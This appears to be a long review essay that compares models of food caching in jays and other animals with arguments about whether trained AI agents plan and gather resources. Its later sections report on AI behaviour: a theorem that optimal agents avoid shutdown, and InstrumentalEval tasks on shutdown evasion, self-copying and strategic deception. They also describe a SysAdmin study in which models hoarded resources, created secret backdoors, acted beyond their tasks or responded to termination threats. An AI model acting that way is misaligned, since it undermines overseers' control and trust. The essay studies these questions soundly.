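Brea and colleagues attribute the model's apparent planning to model-free learning. That is accurate for the experiments in which jays recovered their food, but less so for the breakfast experiment, where no reward ever followed storing. The simulated jays respond to hunger with a built-in rule. If real jays do the same, they succeeded in the breakfast experiment through inherited hoarding behavior that is flexible in its details.

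The rule also fits the later experiments with Eurasian jays, which spread their nuts evenly over three rooms. The birds had gone without their usual food for only an hour and a half. Even with the shortest appetite time the model allows, hunger takes nearly four hours to rise from zero to 0.99, so the weights would not have changed. This support is weak because Brea worked on both studies and knew the earlier result when the model appeared. The Canada jays, which stored food where it was usually available, did the opposite of what the rule predicts.

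*A Memory-Augmented Reinforcement Learning Model of Food Caching Behaviour in Birds* (Brea and Gerstner, 2019) describes an earlier version of the model with a different rule, which made the jay less inclined to store a food where that food was abundant. This rule is closer to the compensatory caching hypothesis as Amodio and colleagues stated it. Both rules lead jays to store more in the no-breakfast room, but an experimenter could distinguish them by adding a third room that was always empty and that the jay visited only after a large meal. Under the abundance rule, the jay should store as much there as in the no-breakfast room, whereas under the hunger rule it should store no more there than in the breakfast room. This test would not show whether jays plan, because a jay that plans might also store no extra food in the third room, since it would expect to arrive there full.

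### How well the model fits

The 28 experiments supplied 1,568 data points, such as the average number of items stored and the results of statistical tests. Eleven of the experiments tested whether jays adapt to future needs, eleven tested their memory, five tested specific satiety, and one was a control. Brea and colleagues wrote each procedure in a small programming language and adjusted the model's parameters until its results matched the published ones as closely as possible.

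Brea and colleagues then picked one to three key statistical tests for each experiment and ran the simulation 1,000 times. A run succeeded if every key test fell on the same side of the 5 per cent significance level as in the real experiment. With the original numbers of birds, 48 to 55 per cent of runs succeeded on average. With ten times as many birds, the model reproduced 85 to 90 per cent of the key results. They argue that if about one in ten of the published findings was a false positive, the model reproduced nearly all the real effects with the larger numbers.

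The higher figure doesn't show that the model gets the size of the effects right, because with ten times as many birds even a small difference becomes significant. The lower figure implies that, if the simulated effects are about as strong as the real ones, a typical real experiment had only about an even chance of producing its published result. The chance of all eleven planning experiments succeeding would then be about 1 in 2,000. Either the model makes the effects too weak, or researchers mostly published the experiments that worked.

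The best evidence for the model comes from removing parts of it. Without changeable caching weights, it did worse only on the planning experiments. When the researchers also removed the memory, it did worse on the memory experiments, and when they removed hunger as well, it failed on specific satiety. Each part helps with the experiments it should, so the model's success does not come merely from having many adjustable parameters.

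Jays store most when food is plentiful, so hunger may not be the only influence on what they store. Brea and colleagues tried a version of their model in which storing a food temporarily reduced the jay's motivation to store more of it, regardless of what the jay had eaten. That version did better on one satiety experiment and worse on two.

### The simulated jay that plans

Brea and colleagues also built a competing model, the Planning-By-Replay Model. It represents hunger and memory in the same way, but before storing food, the simulated jay replays past events to predict what will happen to the food.

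The jay keeps a list of the trays it has met, how hungry it was at the time and what it found. When it is about to store something, it compares the last three entries with earlier parts of the list and picks the closest matches. It then plays the list forward from each match for up to six entries, looking for the tray it is considering. Each time the tray comes up, the jay gives the event a value, which is higher if it was hungry or found fresh food and lower if the food had spoiled or gone. Its readiness to store depends on the sum of

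similarity × *γ*ⁿ × value,

where similarity measures how well the past situation matches the present one, *n* is the number of steps ahead, and *γ*, which is between 0 and 1, makes distant events count for less.

In the breakfast experiment, such a jay might replay a morning in the no-breakfast room one step ahead, with a hunger of 1, and a morning in the other room two steps ahead, with a hunger of 0.1. If *γ* is 0.9 and only hunger counts, the values are 0.9 and 0.08, so the jay stores its nuts mainly in the no-breakfast room. It chooses that room by predicting hunger, while a jay in the Plastic Caching Model chooses it because past hunger has already changed its weights.

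The planning model fitted the 28 experiments no better than the Plastic Caching Model. Brea and colleagues conclude that the results can be explained without mental time travel, the ability to relive past events and imagine future ones. That conclusion seems right, but the equal fit gives no reason to think that jays don't plan.

The planning model is also limited because it can replay events only in the order they happened, whereas a person can combine facts learned on different occasions. Brea and colleagues acknowledge that other models of mental time travel are possible. They also have no simple account of how a brain would carry out the replay, while the changes in the Plastic Caching Model resemble known changes in the connections between nerve cells. This is a reasonable argument for the simpler model, but a weak one while so little is known about how any brain plans.

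### Saving tools through chained values

Lind's 2018 simulation of the ape and raven experiments is much simpler. It has no hunger and no memory for particular events. The simulated animal learns two kinds of value, one for taking an action in a certain situation and one for the situation itself. After each step, it updates them with two rules:

*v* changes by *a* × (*u* + *w*′ − *v*)

*w* changes by *a* × (*u* + *w*′ − *w*)

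Here *v* is the value of the action and *w* is the value of the situation in which the animal took it. The situation that follows has an inborn value *u*, which is high for food and zero for a stone, and a learned value *w*′. The higher an action's *v*, the more often the animal chooses it.

The second rule produces conditioned reinforcement, with value spreading backwards from the food one step at a time.

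Suppose a raven takes a stone from a tray, arrives at the apparatus with it and drops it in for food worth 10. All the learned values start at zero, and *a* is 0.5. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the steps in between.

| After trial | Value of being at the apparatus with a stone | Value of taking the stone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 5 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 6.9 |

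On the first trial, taking the stone gains nothing, because being at the apparatus with a stone has no value yet. By the end of the third trial, taking the stone is worth 5, so the raven will usually prefer it to a treat worth 3.

Neither rule includes the waiting time. A wait matters only if it adds situations to the chain, because value then takes more trials to spread back to the start.

These rules cannot easily explain the New Caledonian crows that chose between a stone and a hook. In Lind's simulation, an action's value depends on the current situation. The box of tools looked the same whichever apparatus the crow had seen five minutes earlier, so a simulated crow could not match its choice to the apparatus. To do that, it would need to remember the apparatus, perhaps with something like the memory in the Plastic Caching Model, but it still would not need to plan.

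### Why a good fit is not enough

If a model reproduces an animal's behavior, the model's mechanism is sufficient to produce that behavior, but the animal may use a different one. For example, a calculator and a child can both get 56 when they multiply seven by eight, but the calculator doesn't do it by remembering a times table.

One model of jays fitted the data but then failed a direct test. *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’* (van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk, 2012) simulated jays that move their food after another bird has watched them hide it. The virtual jays knew nothing about what other birds could see or want. An onlooker made them stressed, and stress made them move food while they were still being watched. This muddled their memory, so they later searched more empty holes, became more stressed and moved more food. Much like real jays, they moved more food after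 being watched, and more still if the onlooker was dominant.

The model had only three adjustable parameters, and the researchers used the same values for both simulated experiments. They also listed four predictions that could prove the model wrong, including that any cause of stress should make jays store or move more food.

*Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress* tested this prediction, which failed because the jays did not store more after losing their caches. The model had matched the behaviour, but one of its central assumptions was probably wrong. Van der Vaart and colleagues had themselves said that their simulations did not rule out reasoning about other minds.

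The Plastic Caching Model had much more freedom to fit the data. Brea and colleagues fitted nearly every experiment separately, so a simulated jay could learn quickly in one experiment and slowly in the next. One of Raby's two experiments produced only five measurements. Even the simplest model in the comparison had 16 adjustable numbers to fit them, two for each of its eight parameters, to describe how that parameter varied among birds. The full model had more.

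When Brea and colleagues tried to fit all the experiments with one set of parameters, none of the models could reproduce how much the results varied. They suggest that the season or something else nobody recorded may have changed the birds' behaviour, which is plausible for an animal that stores mostly in autumn. But some of the same birds took part in several experiments, and a full explanation should be able to describe one population of jays across all of them. The planning model also failed, so this result doesn't favour planning.

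Parsimony is a reasonable basis for preferring the simpler model when nothing else separates two explanations, but a weaker one if the animals already have the more demanding ability. Rats stop pressing a lever for food they have come to dislike, and Brea and colleagues accept that several species show simple forms of model-based learning. If jays can also predict the results of their actions over a few seconds, it is more plausible that they sometimes do so overnight. Still, an experiment that a simulated jay can pass without planning should not count as strong evidence that real jays plan.

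### Learning by association can also produce plans

Lotem and Halpern (2025), in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning*, describe how association could lead to planning, although the debate often treats the two as opposites. In their theory, an animal links things that it often meets one after another, and the links gradually form a network. Links that experience does not repeat fade. In one of their examples, the memory of a thing gains 1 unit each time the animal sees it and loses 0.1 a minute, but becomes permanent if it reaches 4. The memory becomes permanent in about half an hour if the animal sees the thing every five minutes, but never does if the animal sees it once an hour.

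An animal with such a network can start from its present situation and follow the links forward to see where they lead. It can also join links from different experiences into a route it has never taken, as a passenger on the London Underground might combine familiar sections of line into a new journey. This is model-based planning, although the animal built the network by association.

Lotem and Halpern use the theory to explain an experiment with house sparrows. The birds learned that the colour of the sand in a dish predicted whether it held food, how much, and how long the food would take to get. When the food was hidden, they took all three into account, but when they could see it, they chose only by how long it would take to get. A sparrow that preferred the colour that had brought it the most food would have chosen the same way whether or not it could see the food. If it instead followed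 the links forward from what it could see, it would not need the colour to predict whether food was there once the food was visible.

The theory makes the question about jays more precise. The Plastic Caching Model and Lind's simulation both learn by association, but an animal that plans might too. The question is whether the jay uses a predicted outcome when it stores the nut or acts on a value that past events have already changed. *Selection shapes diverse animal minds* (Leadbeater and Thornton, 2025), the introduction to the collection in which the theory appeared, likewise treats so-called simple processes as a central part of cognition, not just as an explanation to rule out.

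### An experiment to separate the two models

Brea and Gerstner wrote in 2019 that new experiments might prove their model wrong. By 2023, Brea and colleagues had used simulations to propose an experiment that they expect to distinguish the Plastic Caching Model from the Planning-By-Replay Model with a moderate number of birds. Simulating an experiment first lets researchers estimate how many birds they need, which could have helped them avoid some of the inconclusive experiments with six birds.

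The Plastic Caching Model gives each combination of food and tray a caching weight, regardless of what happened beforehand, while the planning model searches for past occasions that followed similar events. Based on their equations, the two models should make different predictions when what happens to a tray depends on what the jay saw earlier in the day, so an experiment with this design could distinguish them.

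Suppose a jay sees either a red or a blue tray in the morning and can bury worms in a white tray at noon. The next day, the worms are still there if the morning tray was red but gone if it was blue. Red and blue mornings are equally common and come in an irregular order. In the Plastic Caching Model, good and bad recoveries change the same weights for the white tray, so the jay should bury about as many worms after blue mornings as after red ones. A jay that replays the past should bury fewer after blue mornings, because replaying earlier ones would lead it to the empty tray that followed.

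If real jays buried fewer worms after blue mornings, the Plastic Caching Model would be wrong in its present form, but the jays would not necessarily be planning. An animal can learn to treat a combination of events as a single cue, which Lotem and Halpern call chunking. A jay that did this could learn a separate caching weight for "white tray after blue tray", and bad recoveries would lower that weight without any replay. Researchers would therefore need to simulate a jay that learns combinations, and find a version of the experiment that it fails and the planner passes.

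## Arguments for likening AI training to evolution or to foresight

A simulated jay can store nuts in the right room without predicting the next morning, so an AI agent that gathers money or computing power may not be planning either. The best-known argument that AI agents will gather resources nevertheless assumes that they plan.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to acquire resources. He calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot whose builders gave it only one goal, to play chess. The robot would still try to acquire resources, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more space, time, energy and matter. It would also try to stay switched on, because it cannot play chess when it is off.

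Hormones can trigger a fasting hamster's drive without any prediction, whereas the chess robot's drive follows from its goal and its predictions and would disappear without them. Omohundro thinks it makes no difference whether engineers build the system from neural networks or anything else. But he defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, and training may not produce a system like that.

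He does give a reason to expect consistent planning. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, wasting fuel. A system that can examine and rewrite itself would have reason to remove such inconsistent preferences. That seems right, but a system that weighs changes to itself is already planning, so the argument doesn't explain how it came to plan.

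An agent may also limit how far it pursues a useful resource. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The behavior of wild apes suggests that a planner may store almost nothing when storing isn't worth the effort.

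### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model an agent in a Markov decision process with a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, and the state and action together determine the probability of each next state. A reward function assigns each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as any rule could.

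Suppose an agent can go left, where someone switches it off for good, or right, where it can settle in any of three rooms. The agent maximises its average reward over an endless future, so only the final outcome matters. If the four outcomes have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 ways to assign them. Going left is optimal only in the 6 that assign the 4 to being switched off. Going right is optimal in the other 18, though none of the reward functions includes a bonus for staying on.

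The theorem extends this reasoning to larger environments by comparing two sets of long-run outcomes that the agent can reach. The larger set must contain a copy of the smaller one, meaning that swapping pairs of states would turn the smaller set into part of the larger. Neither set may share states with the agent's other worthwhile long-run outcomes. Under these conditions, for any reward function, at least as many of the possible rearrangements of its rewards among the states favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

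Optimal agents of this kind therefore tend to avoid shutdown when it leaves them no further options. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would also accumulate resources. They define power roughly as an agent's average ability to earn reward across many reward functions, and they give an example in which the route to less power earns more reward under most reward functions.

The theorem does not predict what a trained system will do. The paper acknowledges that training rarely finds an optimal policy and that agents in most real tasks can't observe everything relevant. The theorem also counts every rearrangement equally, whereas engineers choose a reward function for a purpose. An engineer who wants the agent to go left can put the 4 there, although rewards for real tasks are much harder to get right.

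The theorem's most important limit for the comparison with animals is that an optimal policy describes behaviour but not the mechanism that produces it. A table with the single entry "at the fork, go right" is optimal for 18 of the 24 orders, even though it makes no predictions. Andersson and Krebs's condition for hoarding similarly specifies when storing food is advantageous, but not whether the squirrel knows that it is.

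Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, consider a range of decision-makers from optimal to random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that an agent has learned some goal consistent with its training rewards. They prove, under further simplifying assumptions, that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their agent is closer to a real trained system, but they still assume that training gives it a goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that such results are more likely to predict behaviour if agents will have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

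### Training as selection

In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts a neural network's weights (the strengths of its connections) to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Natural selection also preserves behaviour that worked. Neither process requires the resulting animal or agent to represent why the behaviour worked.

In 2007 the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". They carry out behaviours that helped their ancestors reproduce, whether or not those behaviours still help. The explainer *Adaptation executors* gives the example of taste. If our sense of taste adjusted to maximise fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. Eibl-Eibesfeldt's squirrels were also executing an adaptation when they went through the motions of covering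 nuts on a bare floor. By analogy, an AI agent might go on collecting a resource simply because collecting it led to reward in training.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes the related argument that rewarding an AI need not make it seek reward. If a trainer presses a reward button whenever an AI puts rubbish in a bin, the reward strengthens the parts of the network that recognise rubbish and pick it up, because the AI is dealing with rubbish at the time. Evolution selected animals for fitness without making fitness their goal, so selecting agents for reward doesn't guarantee that they will aim at reward.

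Turner's argument supports only part of the comparison with squirrels. He doubts that reward will be an agent's main goal, but thinks the agent may come to aim at getting rubbish into bins and plan accordingly. An intelligent agent might even leave the reward button alone because it predicts that pressing it would change its aims. It could also gather resources by planning, if they would help it clear up more rubbish.

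### Training can also produce a planner

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) argues that training could produce a planner, just as evolution produced people as well as squirrels. It calls a system an optimizer if the system searches internally through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because only its designer did the searching. Plants and most other organisms follow rules that evolution selected, but people also search for ways to reach their goals. If a network that plans does better in training than one that relies on habits, training may favour the planner even if nobody intended to build one.

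The planner's goal may differ from the one its trainers intended. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to aim for doors or for red things. The two goals would produce the same behaviour until someone put the agent in a maze with blue doors and red objects.

The same could happen with resources. If an agent needs tokens to open doors, it may learn to seek them as an instrumental goal, or it may come to seek them for their own sake. An agent that seeks tokens for their own sake would keep collecting them after they had become useless, and so would an agent acting from habit. An experimenter could tell these two apart by blocking the usual way of getting tokens, because only the agent that seeks them for their own sake should look for another way.

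An agent may also combine an urge with planning. In a human example from Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine*, the author's hunger came from evolution, and he worked out that he could satisfy it by opening the fridge and eating a slice of cheese.

### Where the likeness to evolution fails

Hubinger and colleagues themselves don't expect the analogy with evolution to hold up under close scrutiny. One reason is that natural selection changes how common genes are in a population, while training changes the weights of the network that acted. When a squirrel starves, fewer squirrels in the next generation will carry its genes, but no other squirrel's brain changes. Training is therefore more like learning within a lifetime. Turner compares it to eating pizza with friends, where the taste strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the meal. An agent that learns to collect tokens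 because doing so was rewarded has more in common with a jay that stops storing worms after digging up foul ones than with a squirrel burying its first nut.

Selection can still operate alongside training. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as having two levels, in which a slow outer process such as death or bankruptcy shapes and constrains a faster learner. A company that trains ten agents and keeps the best adds such an outer level, but each agent acquires its behaviour mainly through its own training.

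The comparison with inherited behaviour is more apt if the developers stop adjusting the weights when they release the agent. Bad results then no longer change the weights, so a tendency learned in training will be as persistent as an instinct unless the agent can use those results in some other way.

A language model also differs from a squirrel in that it can read a warning and reason about it before acting. Thorstad describes a simple agent that was trained to open chests with keys but, when keys were plentiful, collected them and ignored the chests. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do the same, and it replied that hoarding keys without using them would be counterproductive.

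This suggests that a language model can work out what keys are for, but not that it will always act on that understanding, just as a smoker can explain why smoking is harmful and still smoke. Turner also said in 2022 that he had not yet analysed how starting with a language model would affect his argument.

### A token that stops paying

Suppose that in training an agent loses 1 unit when it collects a token and later gets 3 back, for a net gain of 2. An experimenter then moves the agent to a new setting where tokens return nothing, and tells it so. The agent now loses 1 unit for each token it collects.

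An agent with a model-free habit attaches a learned value *v* to collecting a token, and collects one whenever *v* is above zero. After each token, *v* changes by

*a* × (*r* − *v*),

where *r* is the net result and *a* is the learning rate. By the end of training, *v* is about 2. The announcement doesn't change it, so the agent collects the first worthless token. If *a* is 0.5, *v* falls to 0.5, and the agent collects another. Then *v* falls to −0.25 and the agent stops, having lost 2 units. If *a* is 0.1, it collects 11 tokens before it stops.

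An agent whose urge resembles an inherited instinct collects every token it sees, and its results no longer change this tendency. It loses 20 units on the first 20 tokens and keeps collecting.

A planner predicts that collecting a token will yield 0 − 1 = −1 and that leaving it alone will yield 0, so it leaves the first token alone and loses nothing.

The three agents should also differ in other tests. The table assumes that the planner wants tokens only for what they bring and believes what the experimenter tells it.

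| Test | Habit | Inherited-style urge | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| New resource: discs now do what tokens did | Ignores discs until collecting them has paid, unless they resemble tokens | Ignores discs, unless they resemble tokens | Collects discs from the start |
| Devaluation: tokens become worthless | Goes on until bad results weaken the habit | Goes on indefinitely | Stops at once |
| Having enough: ten tokens complete the task, and extra ones are useless | Goes on past ten until the extra tokens have failed to pay | Goes on past ten, unless the urge has its own cut-off | Stops at ten |
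| Shortened future: the task will end before another token can pay | Goes on collecting | Goes on collecting | Stops when a token can no longer repay its cost |

For the last test, suppose collecting a token uses 1 unit and the token returns 3 units, 1 per round. With two rounds left, the token returns 2 units, so the planner should still collect it. With one round left, it returns only the unit used to collect it, and with none left, that unit is lost. The scrub jays that buried worms in trays with different delays showed no such sensitivity to time.

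An agent that plans can still fail the devaluation test if it doubts the announcement. If it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that tokens still return 3, it expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 from each one and should keep collecting. It should stop only if it is more than two-thirds sure that they are worthless. Experimenters therefore need to check that the agent has good reason to believe the announcement.

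An agent could also pass the test without planning. If similar announcements appeared in training, it may have learned to leave tokens alone whenever it reads the word "worthless". The test should therefore use a kind of announcement that the agent did not see in training.

The test with new resources is the most relevant to Omohundro's argument. A planner might gather a resource it was never rewarded for gathering, whereas an agent acting from habit or urge should gather only things that resemble what it was rewarded for gathering in training. Developers could more easily anticipate what an agent with a habit will collect, but telling it to stop might have less effect.

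### Agents modelled on squirrels and jays

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Coupled Control, Structured Memory, and Verifiable Action in Agentic AI*, note that a squirrel has to correct its leaps, remember its caches and guard against onlookers. They propose that AI agents should likewise combine control, memory and checking in a single system, and they present their proposals as hypotheses to test.

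Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues (2026), in *Caching for the Future*, built and tested a memory system called ScrubJay-Mem. It treats some facts as perishable, like worms, and others as lasting, like peanuts. The location of this morning's meeting soon becomes useless, for example, while a person's profession may stay the same for years. The usefulness of a memory falls with its age according to

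*V* × exp(−*π* × age / *τ*),

where *V* is its initial value, *π* is its perishability and *τ* is how long the system expects it to be useful. When a memory's age equals *τ*, it keeps about 41 per cent of its value if *π* is 0.9, and 95 per cent if *π* is 0.05.

In a test with delays held back from the system, ScrubJay-Mem was the only retrieval-based system with a clearly positive score for generalisation. Removing the decay cut that score to less than a fifth of its original value. However, ScrubJay-Mem did worse than competing systems on tasks that involved consolidating facts.

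Before a task begins, ScrubJay-Mem also loads the memories it predicts the task will require, which Bhandari and colleagues compare to jays storing food for the next morning. This feature could be useful even if jays never plan. The system's success is also not evidence about why other AI systems gather resources, because engineers modelled ScrubJay-Mem on jays, while the other systems' behaviour came from their own training.

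## Experiments on planning and resource gathering in trained AI systems

Researchers can test whether an AI agent plans by reading the numbers inside its neural network while it decides, changing some of them and watching what it does next. They can't do this with a jay. Such tests can settle whether the agent is planning when its behaviour alone leaves that unclear.

### A puzzle-solving agent that plans

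*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so thinking ahead helps.

The agent learned by model-free training over 250 million moves. Its designers gave it no model of how the puzzle works and no procedure for searching through possible moves, which might suggest that it has only habits. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

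The researchers first looked in the network's internal activity for two facts about each square of the grid: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict such facts from that activity. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the network contained information about what the agent would do later in the puzzle.

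The researchers drew the decoded information on the board as arrows, which formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over the first few steps, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes a longer route that would work replaced a shorter one that would not. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the routes became more accurate. The agent began to solve more puzzles with this extra time at about the same stage of training as the routes appeared.

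Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent uses these representations to choose its actions. They built levels with a short route and a long one, in which the agent normally took the short route. They then altered its internal activity so that it represented the squares of the short route as ones it would never step on, and the first step of the long route as one it would take. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on which of the network's three layers they altered, compared with 28 to 34 per cent after random alterations of similar size. Altering the planned route of a box succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of attempts, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random alterations.

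The researchers had marked only the start of the long route, so the agent had to find the rest. This is strong evidence that the agent acts on a plan, but the result is narrow because the network's layout mirrors the grid, which makes planning square by square easier. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a second game and in a second type of network, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in any environment.

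The experiment shows that an agent can learn by a "model-free" method without acting in a model-free way. We therefore can't conclude that an agent has only habits just because developers trained it by reward alone.

### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, looks ahead even though it produces text one piece at a time. The researchers gave it the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model's second line compared his hunger to a starving rabbit. According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the model was already preparing words that rhyme with "grab it" at the break between the lines.

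*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the Anthropic researchers suppressed "rabbit" in the model, it often ended the line with another rhyme, such as "habit", and changed the earlier words to fit, calling the man's hunger a powerful habit. When they inserted "green", the model could end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme.

Because the evidence came from a few examples in one model that outsiders cannot inspect, Maar and colleagues devised a simpler test for open models. They averaged a model's activity at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for lines with another rhyme, and added the difference to the model's activity as it read a new first line. Given a line ending in "wing", one model wrote of soaring above "where true joy will sing". When pushed towards rhymes with "light", it wrote of soaring above "bathed in a golden light".

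This worked to some degree in all 23 models the researchers tested, the smallest of which had a billion parameters, though the evidence of planning was weaker in small models. They also deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. It chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the middle of the line had been leading up to the rhyme.

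These experiments show that the model can choose a rhyme before it reaches the end of the line. It may have learned to do this by imitating people, since poets plan their rhymes and the model has read their poems. But an ability learned by imitation can still be planning, and here the planned rhyme demonstrably affects the words that come before it. The plan covers only a handful of words, so it is closer to a rat pressing a lever than to a jay storing food for the next morning.

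Language models that act in an environment may represent longer plans. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that moves around a grid. Probes could recover from its internal activity a rough map, with the positions of the agent and the goal, and a sequence of several upcoming moves. Probes alone can't establish that an agent uses such information, so Bush and colleagues also altered it in the agent they studied.

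### Foraging with and without a world model

Looking ahead should also help a forager decide when to leave a patch of food that is running out. According to the marginal value theorem, which the ecologist Eric Charnov published in 1976, the forager should leave when its rate of gain in the patch falls to the average rate it can achieve overall, counting travel time.

Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested AI agents on this problem in a simple game with two patches of apples. On its *n*th step in a patch, an agent earned

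30 × exp(−0.01 × *n*),

so the reward fell by about 1 per cent a step, and the patch darkened as it ran down. The patches were 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares apart, depending on the map. The best stay is the one that maximises the total reward from the patch divided by the steps spent there plus the distance to the next patch. With these numbers, an agent should stay about 24 steps when the patches are 3 squares apart and about 40 when they are 9 apart.

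One agent, DreamerV2, learned a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will see next and what reward it will get. Two others, PPO and R2D2, learned without one. R2D2 failed to learn the task, so the researchers compared only the other two, with 25 test runs on each map. DreamerV2 stayed about as long as the theorem predicts, though it tended to stay a little too long, as real animals often do. PPO stayed much too long, and it stayed longest on the map where it should have left soonest. DreamerV2 also scored higher and took more direct routes than PPO.

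Fonseca and colleagues argue that DreamerV2 showed the main elements of future planning that Clayton and others proposed for animals: predicting what will happen, where and when, forming a plan from these predictions, and adapting the plan flexibly. Their evidence includes the agent's "dreams", which they produced by running its world model 50 steps ahead and turning the predictions back into pictures. The pictures showed the patch changing colour as its food ran out.

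The comparison with animal foresight isn't justified. DreamerV2 uses imagined sequences during training to improve its rule for choosing actions. When it plays, it applies that rule to its current situation without imagining where each action would lead. The researchers produced the long dreams for their analysis. DreamerV2 may forage from habit, like a pianist playing a piece she has practised in her head.

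The evidence for flexibility is also weak, because the researchers tested the agents on the same four maps they had used in training. An agent could have learned how long to stay at a patch for each distance. A map with a new distance between patches, such as 15 squares, would have been a better test. It is also unclear whether the world model made the difference. DreamerV2 and PPO differ in many other ways, and the researchers tuned neither of them for the task, so PPO may just have learned this game badly.

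### Do language models reach for power when nobody asks them to?

Unlike a jay, a language model has been trained on stories about misers, embezzlers and power-hungry robots, so it may take resources because that is how such stories usually go. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, call this kind of explanation extrapolation from training text. They reviewed 43 studies that described AI systems in psychiatric terms or induced comparable states in them, and found that none had ruled out this explanation.

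One proposed check is to ask other language models to predict an experiment's result from its materials. If they predict it correctly, the result could have come from the text alone. In one study, GPT-4 seemed anxious after reading about traumatic events. Given that study's materials, three models predicted both the rise in GPT-4's anxiety score and the fall after a relaxation exercise. The same check would suit tests of resource gathering, but the reports of the tests below don't include it.

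Yufei He and colleagues introduced InstrumentalEval in 2025 to test whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It has 76 tasks in six groups: evading shutdown, hacking computers, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deception. Hacking and self-copying come close to resource gathering, but no group is simply about gathering money or computing power.

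Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, reproduce some of the tasks. In one, the model has to organise a climate conference that influential sceptics plan to attend. It is prompted to describe its plans, including steps that people "may not immediately notice". A model that replies with a covert scheme may only be following that suggestion. The test also scores written plans rather than actions.

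Alparslan and colleagues used these tasks to follow one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. After the model had learned from example answers, another language model judged 25 per cent of OLMo's answers to be power-seeking or similar. The share rose to 38 per cent after training on preferred answers. During the next stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers such as maths and coding, it reached 46 per cent early on, then fell to 12 per cent by the end. In a larger version of the model, the share fell from 36 per cent before the last two stages to 22 per cent after them.

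So reinforcement learning doesn't always make such answers more common. The pattern is more reliable than the exact figures, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 69 per cent of answers on average, and on 55 per cent at the peak. A model can solve a maths problem without acquiring anything, so this training did little to encourage either a habit of gathering resources or a plan to do so. A model rewarded for running a business might turn out differently.

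### Agents with real tools

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) recorded how seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI behaved when given a computer to run. Each model worked through sets of ten administration tasks in an isolated Linux environment. In some runs, the prompt included a warning that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of its tests. A judge model looked for actions that went beyond the task, such as hoarding resources, collecting unnecessary data or creating a secret way back in to the system.

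It flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks, and people who checked these agreed about 40, or 1.4 per cent of the total. The corrected rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Resource acquisition averaged 0.9 per cent before correction.

Some of these cases look more like confusion than ambition. Gemini 2.5 Pro could see the names of upcoming tasks, and it sometimes started on them unasked, guessing at what they required. When threatened with termination, Claude Opus 4.6 went back to repair earlier tasks if its pass rate was just below 70 per cent, and it said openly what it was doing. It may have wanted to keep running, or it may have taken the warning as an instruction to keep its pass rate up. Instructions have a large effect. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was told outright to acquire extra privileges, the judge flagged all 40 runs.

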